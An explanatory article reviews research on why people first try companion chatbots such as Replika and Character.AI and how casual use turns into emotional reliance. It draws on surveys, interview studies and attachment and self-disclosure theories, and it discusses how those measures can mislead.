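# How people start using companion chatbots such as Replika and come to rely on them emotionally

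## What is a companion chatbot, and what counts as emotional reliance on one?

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that its maker sells mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka released in November 2017, is one of the oldest still running and one of the most studied. Many people first open such an app because they are curious, bored or interested in the technology. Some later turn to it for comfort, and some of those find it hard to stop. Psychologists and computer scientists have used interviews, surveys, follow-up studies and experiments to try to learn how casual use leads to emotional reliance, and how often it does.

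### Replika

Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, co-founded Luka around 2012. Its main product at the time was a chatbot that recommended restaurants. By her account, a friend died in 2015, she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot, and talking with it helped her remember their conversations. Replika grew out of that experiment, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, traces the app's name to it. In the version released to the public, each user creates a new character instead of copying a dead person. Replika had 2 million users by January 2018, 10 million by January 2023 and more than 40 million in 2025. These figures look like running totals of sign-ups, which don't measure how many people kept using the app after first trying it.

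According to Replika's setup instructions, a new user enters a first name, an email address and pronouns, then picks a gender and a 3D avatar for the chatbot. On a phone, the user also adjusts its hair, skin tone and eye colour, names it and collects a first "daily login reward" before any conversation. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, walked through Replika and four rival apps in November 2025 and also encountered a long questionnaire about the user's wishes and mental health. The avatar then appears in a room that the user can redecorate. So even someone who downloaded Replika as a joke has chosen a face and a name for it, and has perhaps answered questions about their mental health, by the time they send the first message.

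Basic conversation on Replika is free. Replika Pro, a subscription, lets users set the relationship to "Romantic Partner", see romantic pictures unblurred and exchange voice messages. Replika Ultra includes everything in Pro and adds what Luka calls smarter replies and more emotional intelligence, along with daily reflections on the user's chats. The app also has two in-app currencies, coins and gems. Hwb's *Replika*, a guide for families from the Welsh government's education platform, explains that users earn coins by logging in and completing "quests", and mostly buy gems with real money. Users can spend both on clothes, room furnishings and personality traits.

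According to press accounts, roughly a quarter of Replika users have paid for an annual subscription, and 60% of paying users have described the relationship as romantic. Luka therefore charges fairly directly for closeness, and it earns more when free users come to want more of it. It withdrew erotic conversation in February 2023 and restored it for existing users in late March. Replika's current App Store page has a different emphasis, advertising "the AI to do life with", an app for adults that checks in unprompted and nudges users to call a friend or take a walk.

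### What happens when the user presses send

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. The rest of the product supplies the chatbot's name and its history with the user, which the model does not have on its own.

For an experiment reported in *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) built about the simplest working companion chatbot. It consisted only of GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, with a few sentences of standing instructions and, from the second weekly session onward, the participant's earlier chats. The instructions began "You are an AI companion" and told the model to listen, respond to whatever the user shared and keep each reply under 150 words.

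Each time a user sends a message, a companion chatbot combines its persona instructions, any information it has stored about the user, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model continues that text with a likely reply. In the basic design, the model does not change from one day to the next, so information from earlier conversations carries over only through the stored text.

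Luka, the company that makes Replika, says the chatbot combines its own language models with other firms' models and scripted dialogue, so a person may have written some of the replies in advance. Luka also says users can read, add and delete some of Replika's memories in a tab, while a deeper layer of memory draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. The style of the replies adapts too, and Fortune (2022) relayed reports from users who found their chatbot mimicking them.

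Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her sister has an operation on Thursday. The software saves this as a note. On Friday it adds the note to the model's input, and the model generates a question about the sister. The user may well feel that someone remembered and cared.

Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Hwang and colleagues draw on the work of the psychologist Nicholas Epley and co-workers, who argue that people do this more when they have human qualities in mind that they could apply, when they need to deal effectively with the thing, and when they lack strong ties to other people. One reviewer on Replika's App Store page asks its developer, Luka, to allow a second AI to keep the first company on busy days, because "he has mentioned boredom and loneliness before". Not everyone who is warm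 towards a chatbot believes it has feelings. Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s found that people applied norms of politeness to ordinary computers without consciously believing the machines were human, so thanking a chatbot is weak evidence about what the user thinks it is.

### Character.AI and the general-purpose assistants

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. It works on the same principle but offers many personas, which users write and publish for one another, often basing them on fictional characters or celebrities. The company barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In a December 2 notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named a buyer that bid over $32 million and intends to keep the platform running. A court hearing on the sale is due on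 December 7 and 8.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, sold mainly for tasks and information. Rauh and colleagues distinguish companion apps by their marketing and by how far a user can customise the character, down to its age, backstory and "thoughts". The two differ more in how they are presented than in the kind of software. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) point out in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that therapy and companionship have become prominent uses of general-purpose assistants as well.

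### Four things that are easy to confuse

Frequent use refers only to how often someone uses a chatbot. Suh and colleagues, for instance, asked 114 American adults how often they used each of 13 chatbots, from "never" to "multiple times per day", and took each person's highest answer.

Emotional reliance means regularly turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage feelings, to the point that the person would miss it if it were gone. Emotional dependence is reliance that the person finds hard to control or that crowds out other parts of life. In much of computer science, "reliance" instead means acting on a system's recommendation, such as a suggested diagnosis.

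Two questionnaire items show how close emotional reliance is to dependence. Both come from a 12-item scale of dependency on language models, which *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested on 386 people in Spain. The first, "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone", describes reliance and could also apply to phoning a relative. In the second, "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others", the chatbot has begun to take the place of people, which is at least a step towards dependence. The scale counts both items towards a single "relationship dependency" score, so a middling score doesn't show which one a person agreed with.

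Problematic use is a survey measure that researchers adapted from scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction, which themselves drew on diagnostic criteria for substance and behavioural disorders. Suh and colleagues define it as use that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. They started from the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers problems such as preoccupation, lost sleep, neglected tasks and hiding one's use from others. Most of these can occur without someone seeking comfort from a chatbot. For example, a student who cannot start an essay without ChatGPT and stays up half the night using it could score high.

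Three components recur in these addiction-style scales. Hwang and colleagues measured them by asking companion chatbot users to rate, from 1 to 7, items adapted from a Facebook addiction scale.

| Component | What it means | From a sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thinking and behaviour | "spending a lot of time thinking about or chatting with my AI companion" |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | "feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more" |
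| Withdrawal | Stopping or cutting down feels bad | "becoming restless or troubled if prohibited from using my AI companion" |

The wording of these items affects what they measure. Someone who chats for hours can agree with the salience item, so it partly measures frequency of use. The withdrawal item asks people to imagine a ban, and they may be poor at predicting their reactions. Distress at losing access is also not necessarily a sign of emotional reliance. *Always Want to Use it for Everything (2026)*, a study of how young adults see AI dependence, discusses an item on another scale about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" without access to a chatbot. An office worker who needs a chatbot to finish a report on time could agree with that item without relying on the chatbot emotionally.

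Scales with the same name can also differ in content. Suh and colleagues dropped two of the original 11 items, on anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and on failed attempts to cut down, because a separate dependence questionnaire in the same survey already covered them. The choice is reasonable, but it means the main score leaves out withdrawal and failed self-control, two of the more worrying signs.

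In their data, problematic use was more closely related to emotional purpose than to frequency of use. They measured emotional purpose by asking whether people used AI to manage their feelings and to overcome difficulties. Problematic use correlated with it at .69 and with frequency at .44, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those figures shows that problematic use shared nearly half its variation with emotional purpose and about a fifth with frequency. Some of this difference probably arises because the problematic-use scale includes questions about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Only seven of the 114 participants averaged above the midpoint of that scale, although the typical participant used a chatbot often.

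Tran and colleagues make the related criticism that addiction-style scales can give similar scores to someone who uses a chatbot intensively for work and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. Their own scale measures "instrumental" dependency, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot, separately from relationship dependency. The two were related but distinct, sharing about a third of their variation. Tran and colleagues also allow that dependency can be harmless, which most of the older scales were not designed to do.

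Marta, an invented example, is a nurse who works night shifts. She talks to Replika for ten minutes before work and twenty minutes after it, mostly about her patients, because nobody she knows is awake. She stops when she means to, sleeps well and sees her friends at weekends, but she would be miserable for weeks if the app shut down.

Marta is at the top of the frequency scale. She relies on Replika emotionally by any sensible definition, and would strongly agree that it helps her feel less alone when she needs to talk. But she is not emotionally dependent. She would disagree with nearly every item about lost sleep, neglected tasks or secrecy, so her problematic-use score is low. On the three components in the table, she might answer 2 for salience, 1 for tolerance and 6 for withdrawal. A researcher who averaged these would get 3, which is below the midpoint of the scale, and could easily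 conclude that Replika does not mean much to her.

Marta might instead open the app only on Sundays, plan to use it for an hour but stay on until four in the morning, and sometimes miss work on Monday. Her frequency score would then drop to once a week, while her problematic-use score would rise.

Her answers do not show how she came to rely on Replika. Perhaps she downloaded it out of curiosity, and its stored memories and questions about her day built a habit she would not otherwise have had. Or perhaps she already needed someone to talk to at seven in the morning, and without the app she would have found an online forum or a radio phone-in. A single survey of current users is unlikely to distinguish these explanations. For example, Hwang and colleagues' 303 respondents all had to be current users of Replika or Character.AI, which excluded anyone who had tried one, lost interest and deleted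 it. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the people in the study differ from the people the claim is about.

Casual use of a chatbot may produce emotional reliance, or people who were already going to rely on something may find the chatbot. If use creates the reliance, people whom researchers assign to talk to a chatbot should come to rely on it more than similar people who carry on as before. If chatbots mostly attract people already looking for support, those who end up relying on one should differ from other users on the day they sign up. Both explanations could be true, for different people or even for the same person.

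## Why do people first try a companion chatbot?

When people explain why they use a companion chatbot, curiosity and entertainment are usually more common answers than loneliness. If those answers are accurate, most people don't download one for comfort, and those who later rely on it for comfort may not have wanted that at first. But few surveys ask why people first tried one, and the answers may be unreliable for several reasons.

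### What Replika users said in 2019

Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, put the question directly. In the spring and summer of 2019 they recruited 66 Replika users through social media, including Facebook and Reddit, and asked them, "Why did you decide to try Replika?" Just over half were men, nearly two-thirds were single, and their average age was about 33. People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. They left out replies such as "n/a" and analysed 59 answers. (The paper mentions only five exclusions, so two people are unaccounted for.)

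| Reason | People, out of 59 | Share | From one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interest | 27 | 46% | "I was curious about the technology" |
| Interest in AI | 19 | 32% | "Always fascinated by chatbots" |
| Word of mouth | 14 | 24% | "My husband uses it" |
| Loneliness | 14 | 24% | "I was living alone at the time" |
| Mental health | 5 | 8% | "I needed help with panic attacks" |
| Companionship | 4 | 7% | "To have a companion to speak with" |
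| Self-improvement | 4 | 7% | "become more confident" |
| Physical health | 4 | 7% | "I'm disabled and don't get much social interaction" |

One answer could count under several headings, so the table has 91 entries for 59 people. If Marta, the invented night-shift nurse, had answered that a colleague showed her the app, that she wondered how good it was, and that nobody she knew was awake at seven in the morning, she would count under word of mouth, general interest and loneliness. The published counts don't show how much the 46% who were generally interested and the 24% who were lonely overlap, and all 14 of the lonely people may have been curious too.

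The headings also don't always separate people's reasons clearly. "General interest" includes people who were bored, and boredom can come from having nobody to talk to. "Word of mouth" describes how people heard about Replika more than why they wanted it. The four people under "physical health" wanted Replika because illness or disability kept them from seeing others, which is close to loneliness. If they are counted with the 14 who were lonely and the four who wanted companionship, between 24% and 37% came at least partly for company, depending on how many people appear under more than one heading. Calculated the same way, between 46% and 78% came at least partly out of general interest or an interest in AI.

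Only one person said they first tried Replika to vent, "to something that won't judge me", and nobody mentioned wanting advice. But when asked what they usually talked about with Replika, 20% of respondents mentioned their emotions, 17% sex or intimacy and 12% love. Some had probably found uses for Replika that they didn't have in mind at the start. Ta-Johnson and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that a single survey can't test it.

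The 46% figure is based on 59 answers from Replika users who volunteered through social media. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a more recent review of research on chatbots and relationships, still uses these answers to describe why people download companion chatbots. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed people who had already befriended a chatbot and found a similar mix of reasons, including curiosity, an interest in AI and emotional needs.

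### Newer surveys

The best recent survey is of teenagers. For Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. They then asked those 758 users why they use AI companions and let them choose up to three reasons:

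| Reason | Share of users |
|---|---|
| It's entertaining | 30% |
| Curious about the technology | 28% |
| It gives advice | 18% |
| Always available to talk | 17% |
| Doesn't judge me | 14% |
| Can say things I wouldn't tell friends or family | 12% |
| Easier than talking to real people | 9% |
| Helps me practise social skills | 7% |
| Helps me feel less lonely | 6% |

Entertainment and curiosity again lead, and loneliness comes last. But several of the reasons in between suggest that the chatbot was giving teenagers something they weren't getting from other people. A boy who finds it easier to talk to a chatbot than to his classmates may well be lonely, even if he doesn't give loneliness as a reason. Teenagers were also giving their reasons for using companions, not for starting, so a 15-year-old who started out of curiosity and stayed for the advice might have ticked only "advice". The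 survey's definition of an AI companion was broad enough to include ChatGPT or Claude when someone used it as a companion.

The closest recent equivalent for adults is a May 2026 survey by Elon University, reported in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). It covered American adults who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, such as entertaining themselves, discussing their feelings or romantic chat. Two-thirds had used it to entertain themselves, and 20% had used it for company when they felt lonely. The entertainment figure was bound to be high because that use alone qualified someone for the survey. Far more respondents had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant (83%), than Character.AI (8%). Like the teenage survey, this one covers what people do now, so it offers little evidence about why they started.

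Fans of films, games and books have another reason to try Character.AI, which lets them talk to the characters. Lopez and Taylor (2026), in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*, analysed 813 Reddit comments in which fans explained their use of it. Many wanted to talk to a favourite character or continue a story, while others said they were bored, lonely or frightened of real people. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a larger analysis of posts about Character.AI, classed about a fifth of the motives it found as immersion in a fictional world. Fans who want this are not mainly drawn by curiosity about the technology, and they may not be lonely. Their motives have no obvious place in the 2019 table, because Replika gives each user one new character instead of a library of familiar ones.

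Women who talked to a magazine journalist about their Replikas in 2023 often said they had created one out of curiosity and quickly fallen for its constant kindness. One woman in the article had a verbally abusive boyfriend, and another had a husband who was dying. A woman in either situation could truthfully say she had been curious, but that answer would leave out much of why she welcomed the chatbot's kindness.

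### How people hear about the apps

In the 2019 survey, the people who mentioned how they found Replika named news articles, user reviews, social media, internet searches, friends and family. One man saw a review by a YouTuber he followed and "thought it looked like fun". Ta-Johnson and colleagues suggest that recommendations from friends and relatives are especially persuasive because they come from trusted people, many of whom have used the app themselves. Fans of Character.AI gave similar accounts years later. Lopez and Taylor found many comments in which the only explanation was that a sister or cousin had shown the commenter the app.

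Some users now promote companion chatbots themselves. For her master's thesis, *Not only can you be anyone*, Myllyviita (2026) interviewed nine women who make characters for Character.AI. She recruited most of them through TikTok posts that had appeared in her own feed, and these women mainly used their accounts to share the characters they had made. Someone scrolling through TikTok for Call of Duty videos could therefore come across a soldier from the game to chat with, without looking for a chatbot. But interviews with nine women, most of them recruited on TikTok, can't show how common this route is.

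Luka has also advertised Replika, mostly with attractive female avatars. Its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said that these brought in more subscribers than male avatars did. These advertisements probably attract people who already want a girlfriend, while YouTube reviews attract people who like trying unusual new apps. The mix of motives among new users may therefore depend quite a lot on where Luka is advertising at the time.

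Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in June 2020 that half a million people had downloaded Replika that April, its largest monthly gain until then. Much of the world was under lockdown at the time. Isolation is a likely explanation, since the technology had not suddenly become more interesting, although people stuck at home also had more time to be bored and to read about apps. Unlike the surveys, this evidence doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own motives. It suggests that being cut off from others can lead large numbers of people to try a companion chatbot.

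### Were they really just curious?

The 2019 answers came from early users of a fairly primitive product. One man had wanted "to see if the AI was actually like speaking with another human". This sort of curiosity seems to have survived, even though by 2025 anyone could find that out by opening ChatGPT. Of the teenage users surveyed in 2025, 28% said they were curious about the technology. The comments that Lopez and Taylor collected, 96% of them from 2025, are weaker evidence. "Got curious" was among the four most strongly linked word pairs, but that statistic measures how reliably the two words appear together compared with chance, and a pair can score highly without many people using it.

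Surveys of current users also miss people who tried a companion chatbot and gave up. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May 2026 had tried a companion app. Ten per cent of all respondents had used one exactly once, which is more than a quarter of those who had tried one. Such people are unlikely to join a Facebook group for Replika users. Verasight did not ask why they had tried it, but a reasonable guess is that many were just curious. If so, a survey like the 2019 one understates how many people first try a chatbot out of curiosity, though it could still overstate how many of those who stayed were *only* curious.

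Embarrassment probably leads people to underreport loneliness as a reason for first trying a companion chatbot, because curiosity is easier to admit. *Digital Companionship* (2025), based on a survey of 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviews with 30, found that social stigma was one of the difficulties users described.

Asking people for their main reason for using a chatbot may miss its role as a companion. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason when the other options were entertainment, productivity and curiosity. But when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Even among those who had chosen another main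 reason, 46.8% used such terms.

The gap shows that asking for a single reason badly undercounts companionship in current use, because a question that allows one answer misses any second reason. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed these users again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), they replaced the question with a separate rating for each purpose, because people's answers had shown that the purposes often went together. The four in ten users need not have been hiding their loneliness, since someone who mainly wants entertainment can still call a character a friend, particularly in a role-play where the character *is* a friend. Some of the friendships may also have begun after the person joined, so the gap is only indirect evidence of why people first tried a chatbot.

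Wording affects survey results even when people can give several answers. In the Elon University survey, 20% said they had used AI for companionship when they felt lonely, and 23% said they had done so when "lonely or depressed". But 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could explain part of the difference. The last statement is also milder, since people can agree with it without calling themselves lonely.

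People may find loneliness easier to mention once it has eased. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found loneliness given as a reason for starting in 1.2% of cases, slightly below general curiosity at 1.5%, but reduced loneliness mentioned as a benefit in 12.2%. The figures for how people started are all tiny, presumably because most posts don't discuss it, so they are a poor guide to how common each reason is. Still, some of those who felt less lonely afterwards must have been lonely to begin with, or at least have come to see themselves that way.

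Embarrassment can't be the full explanation, however. Lopez and Taylor found that when a stranger on Reddit asked people why they used Character.AI, they often answered with just "loneliness". The 2019 survey was also anonymous, and about a quarter of its respondents mentioned loneliness unprompted. Since not mentioning loneliness isn't the same as denying it, 24% looks more like a minimum than a best estimate. There is little reason to think that most of those who said they were curious were making it up.

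The accuracy of people's memories is harder to check, because none of these surveys compared the reasons people remembered with anything they had said when they signed up. Nearly everyone in the 2019 survey was recalling a decision from less than two years before, because Replika was still that new. They could probably remember seeing a video or an article, but may have found it harder to remember how they had felt. A person who now depends on Replika might remember having been lonelier than they were, because that would explain why they came to depend on it. Another might prefer to remember a harmless experiment that went further than they intended.

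Luka, the company that makes Replika, may already have records of why people first try the app, in their answers to the setup questionnaire that Rauh and colleagues encountered. Users answer it before their relationship with the chatbot begins, so the relationship can't influence their answers. If Luka compared those answers with how people used the app months later, it could see how many of its most reliant users had asked for comfort on the first day.

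## How do users say a trial became a relationship?

Most of the detailed evidence on how a first try becomes a closer relationship comes from interviews. In the best-known interview study, *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had each made friends with a Replika. The researchers used these accounts to develop a model in which the relationship begins superficially, soon becomes emotional and eventually settles down.

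### From curiosity to a settled bond

*Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Marita Skjuve worked, gives more detail about the 18 users. She found the 11 men and 7 women, whose average age was 36, through places such as Facebook pages for Replika users, and interviewed them by telephone in spring 2019. Most told her they had been curious about the technology and had not set out to form a close relationship, but almost all said they now had one. One woman remembered Replika as "just sort of a fun little thing to do" before it became intimate.

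The model has an exploratory stage, an affective stage and a stable stage. During the exploratory stage, users keep to superficial topics, and curiosity brings them back. During the affective stage, they talk about their feelings, and their trust grows as they reveal more. Skjuve and colleagues found that this emotional talk began quickly. By the stable stage, people may use Replika less often, but it still matters to them.

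If that is right, a fall in use is hard to interpret. Someone who talks to Replika for two hours a day in March and ten minutes a day in September may be losing interest, or may feel secure enough in the relationship to need less time. Usage records would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask her how she would feel about losing Replika.

One person Skjuve interviewed said, "I could never bring myself to delete it", and also said that getting comfortable with Replika had made it easier to talk to other people. This person clearly relied on Replika emotionally, but doesn't sound dependent on it. SINTEF also reports that Replika may have led some users to withdraw from the outside world, which they didn't see as a bad thing, so an interviewer who asked only about harm could have missed this withdrawal.

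Everyone in the study already had a friendship with Replika and was looking back on how it began. The model therefore leaves out curious users who got bored, and hindsight may have made a messy few months seem like an orderly progression.

### How small disclosures add up

Skjuve and colleagues based their interviews on social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973 to explain how people get to know each other. According to the theory, people become closer through self-disclosure, or telling each other about themselves. Disclosure has breadth, meaning the range of subjects, and depth, meaning how private they are. Coworkers who chat about football, television and the weather have some breadth but little depth. People also weigh the benefits of each disclosure against its drawbacks, and tend to disclose more when the benefits are larger.

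In a hypothetical case, a man installs Replika to see how good it is. He asks whether it ever gets bored, and the reply is friendly and ends with a question about his day. He types that work was bad, and the chatbot sympathizes and asks what happened. He feels slightly better, without having complained to anyone he knows. The next evening he opens the app because work was bad again, and he mentions that he is afraid of losing his job, which he hasn't told his wife. The reply is kind again. After a few weeks, he regularly turns to Replika when he has bad news.

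His reason for opening the app changed on the second evening, when he wanted relief more than he wanted to test the software. From then on, each disclosure that went well gave him a reason to make another and gave the chatbot more to ask him about.

Each of those steps could have gone wrong with a person. A colleague might have gossiped, and his wife might have worried. Skjuve's impression was that relationships with Replika develop much as human ones do, but that people share secrets earlier because they don't risk being judged. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 users of companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, and several described problems with confiding in people that a chatbot let them avoid. One had the same anxieties so often that it seemed unfair to keep bringing them to friends. Another, who is autistic, said that people judged them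 for oversharing. A third didn't want to burden the people around them.

*Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (Xie and Pentina, 2022) quotes a Replika user who started out of curiosity: "I just first wanted to test out how this AI works". The chatbot was better than expected, so the user tried role-play and kissing, then talked about an ex, found that this helped, and "got really close to her". But the user also hoped that Replika could help with struggles and anxiety "that I had back then".

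Skjuve and colleagues distinguish a practical basis for trust from an emotional one, and Xie and Pentina's interviews suggest that users can trust a chatbot emotionally without trusting it practically. Their interviewees talked to Replika about worries and loneliness but usually withheld their full names and addresses, because they thought the company might use these for advertising or the chatbot might repeat them to other users. People who used Replika more intensively tended to worry less about this.

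The interviews can't establish that disclosure causes closeness. People also tell more to those they already feel close to, so the causation probably runs in both directions. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to vary how much people disclose and see whether those who disclose more feel closer afterward.

### New users over twelve weeks

To reduce reliance on hindsight, Skjuve's group interviewed 25 new Replika users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). Relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but people differed a good deal in when they began to open up and in what happened afterwards. They tended to grow closer to Replika when it could join in many kinds of activity and when it met deeper needs for social contact and self-reflection.

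Some of the relationships ended, partly because of technical problems and unpredictable behaviour. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review, summarises the interviews as showing that glitches and updates destroyed some users' trust and left them grieving for the bond. These users had versions of Replika built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very primitive by today's standards. A chatbot that forgot a user's sister or suddenly changed the subject would have made it harder to believe that anyone was listening.

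The researchers also sent questionnaires every two weeks to 28 new users, some of whom were also in the interview study. Skjuve discusses both studies in her doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025). She and her colleagues identified four patterns in how disclosure developed among these users. The range of topics could narrow as a relationship matured, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that it would keep widening. Because the two samples overlap, the questionnaires add detail to the interviews but don't independently confirm them.

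People also found seemingly trivial conversations, such as those about their day, personal or intimate. This suggests that sharing bigger and bigger secrets is only part of how people become close to a chatbot. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees has coffee with her chatbot in the morning, checks in at lunch and in the afternoon, and spends part of the evening with it. Eom and Renner cite research on human relationships which found that regularly talking about daily life is one of the main ways people maintain close relationships. Someone could come to rely on a chatbot this way without ever telling it a secret.

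### What differs from friendship with a person

Disclosure between people is normally mutual. If one person admits that their marriage is failing and the other replies with a remark about the weather, the conversation probably won't get much deeper. A chatbot can generate a worry in reply, but it has no reputation or marriage to risk. Skjuve concludes in a thesis that social penetration theory must account for this difference if it is to apply to chatbots at all.

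Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users for *Beyond Human Bonds* and also found stages like those of human relationships, with self-disclosure deepening intimacy. But users often got emotional support without expecting to give anything back. *My AI Friend* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2022), based on 19 interviews, likewise describes a friendship that centres on the user's own interests and may not be mutual.

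This lopsidedness probably makes reliance easier. A human friend gets tired, has other plans and sometimes wants to talk about her own divorce, which limits how much anyone can lean on her and gives those who do some practice at listening. A user who doesn't expect to give a chatbot anything back doesn't face that limit or get that practice, at least in that relationship.

Nikolajczyk and colleagues found that users noticed technical limitations such as poor memory, but that these did little to hinder the relationship. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that technical trouble could end relationships. Better software may partly explain the difference. But Skjuve's group recruited people near the start, so they could observe some of them giving up, whereas people interviewed about an established relationship have, almost by definition, put up with its faults.

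Users can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is software. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had real human qualities. A user in another study wrote of her Replika that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other.

### Is it attachment?

Attachment theory is a different explanation of how these bonds form. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it to explain why young children cling to their parents. A frightened child seeks out a parent, and if the parent is reliably there, the child calms down and goes back to exploring. Later psychologists extended the theory to friends and romantic partners, and some extended it to objects and celebrities. Psychologists usually look for four markers of an attachment, and Xie and Pentina found examples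 of each when they interviewed Replika users.

| Marker | What it means | Example from Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Keeping the other close | Leaving the app open while working |
| Safe haven | Turning to the other for comfort | Talking to Replika when anxious or lonely |
| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to try new things | Being more open with friends |
| Separation distress | Being upset by absence or loss | Expecting to be "really sad" without it |

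Xie and Pentina messaged 42 people who had recently posted in a Reddit community for Replika users, and 12 agreed to be interviewed. They report 14 respondents, apparently because they also interviewed themselves. Nine of the 14 described some attachment. Four felt deeply attached or even addicted, while the other five spoke of a "connection". Three respondents later read a draft and said it represented their experience well.

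Most of Xie and Pentina's respondents said they had downloaded Replika because they were lonely and needed someone to talk to, while Skjuve's interviewees had mostly been curious. The pandemic probably explains much of the difference, since Skjuve did her interviews in 2019 and lockdowns or online classes had cut several of Xie and Pentina's respondents off from other people. One man worked opposite shifts to his wife and talked to Replika at lunch and at home in the evening because he missed talking to her.

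The two theories differ on when a casual user should become attached. In social penetration theory, a contented person who keeps chatting and revealing more should gradually grow closer to the chatbot. In attachment theory, distress triggers the search for comfort, so the same person might treat Replika as a toy for months and become attached only after a breakup or a death. One of Xie and Pentina's respondents fits the attachment account well. He had felt close to his Replika during the pandemic, but when social distancing eased he found its replies "annoying" and became indifferent and rude towards it. Another respondent had chatted enough to reach levels 43 and 37 with his two Replikas, but felt no connection because they were "merely programs".

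In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, makes the stronger claim that users of companion chatbots show all four markers. De Freitas argues that these products provoke especially strong attachment because they combine personal replies, apparent empathy, constant availability and a lack of judgement. A pet is affectionate but can't discuss a bad day, and a celebrity can't reply to every fan.

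His best evidence comes from surveys he ran with colleagues. Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, and only a family member ranked higher. ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their chatbot more than any other technology in the survey, including favourite apps, cars and voice assistants, and only a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it, which suggests they imagined something closer to bereavement than to losing a useful product, though they were predicting their reaction to a loss that hadn't happened.

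The evidence that chatbots provide a secure base is weaker, as De Freitas acknowledges. In one study, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. Another activity, such as joining a running club, might have had the same effect, and De Freitas notes that such studies rarely compare chatbots with other kinds of support.

His evidence for the four markers also comes from different groups of people. The evidence on keeping the chatbot close comes partly from Xie and Pentina's interviews, the evidence on mourning from surveys and Reddit posts, and some of the evidence on comfort from experiments with people who were not necessarily attached to anything. Xie and Pentina did look for all four markers in one group, but they organised their results by theme, so it isn't clear whether any one person showed all four. Staying close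 is also weaker evidence of attachment to a chatbot than to a parent, because a frightened child has to cross the room to reach a parent, while a Replika user only has to keep the app open.

Attachment is a bond with a *particular* other, so a more demanding test is whether a user would accept an equally good replacement. Suppose another company offered Marta, the invented night-shift nurse, a chatbot that listened just as well and was also available at seven in the morning. If she switched without regret, she had been relying on a service. "Attachment" would be a better word if the new chatbot felt like a stranger to her. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, proposes studying people who have lasting difficulty when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. It calls this difficulty "AI attachment dysregulation" and presents it as an idea to test,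 not an established syndrome.

Researchers have begun to measure attachment to AI directly. The editorial describes a 15-item scale, developed with 1,259 people, that covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. None of these corresponds neatly to a secure base or separation distress, so a high score would show that someone has a bond with an AI system, but not that the bond works as Bowlby described.

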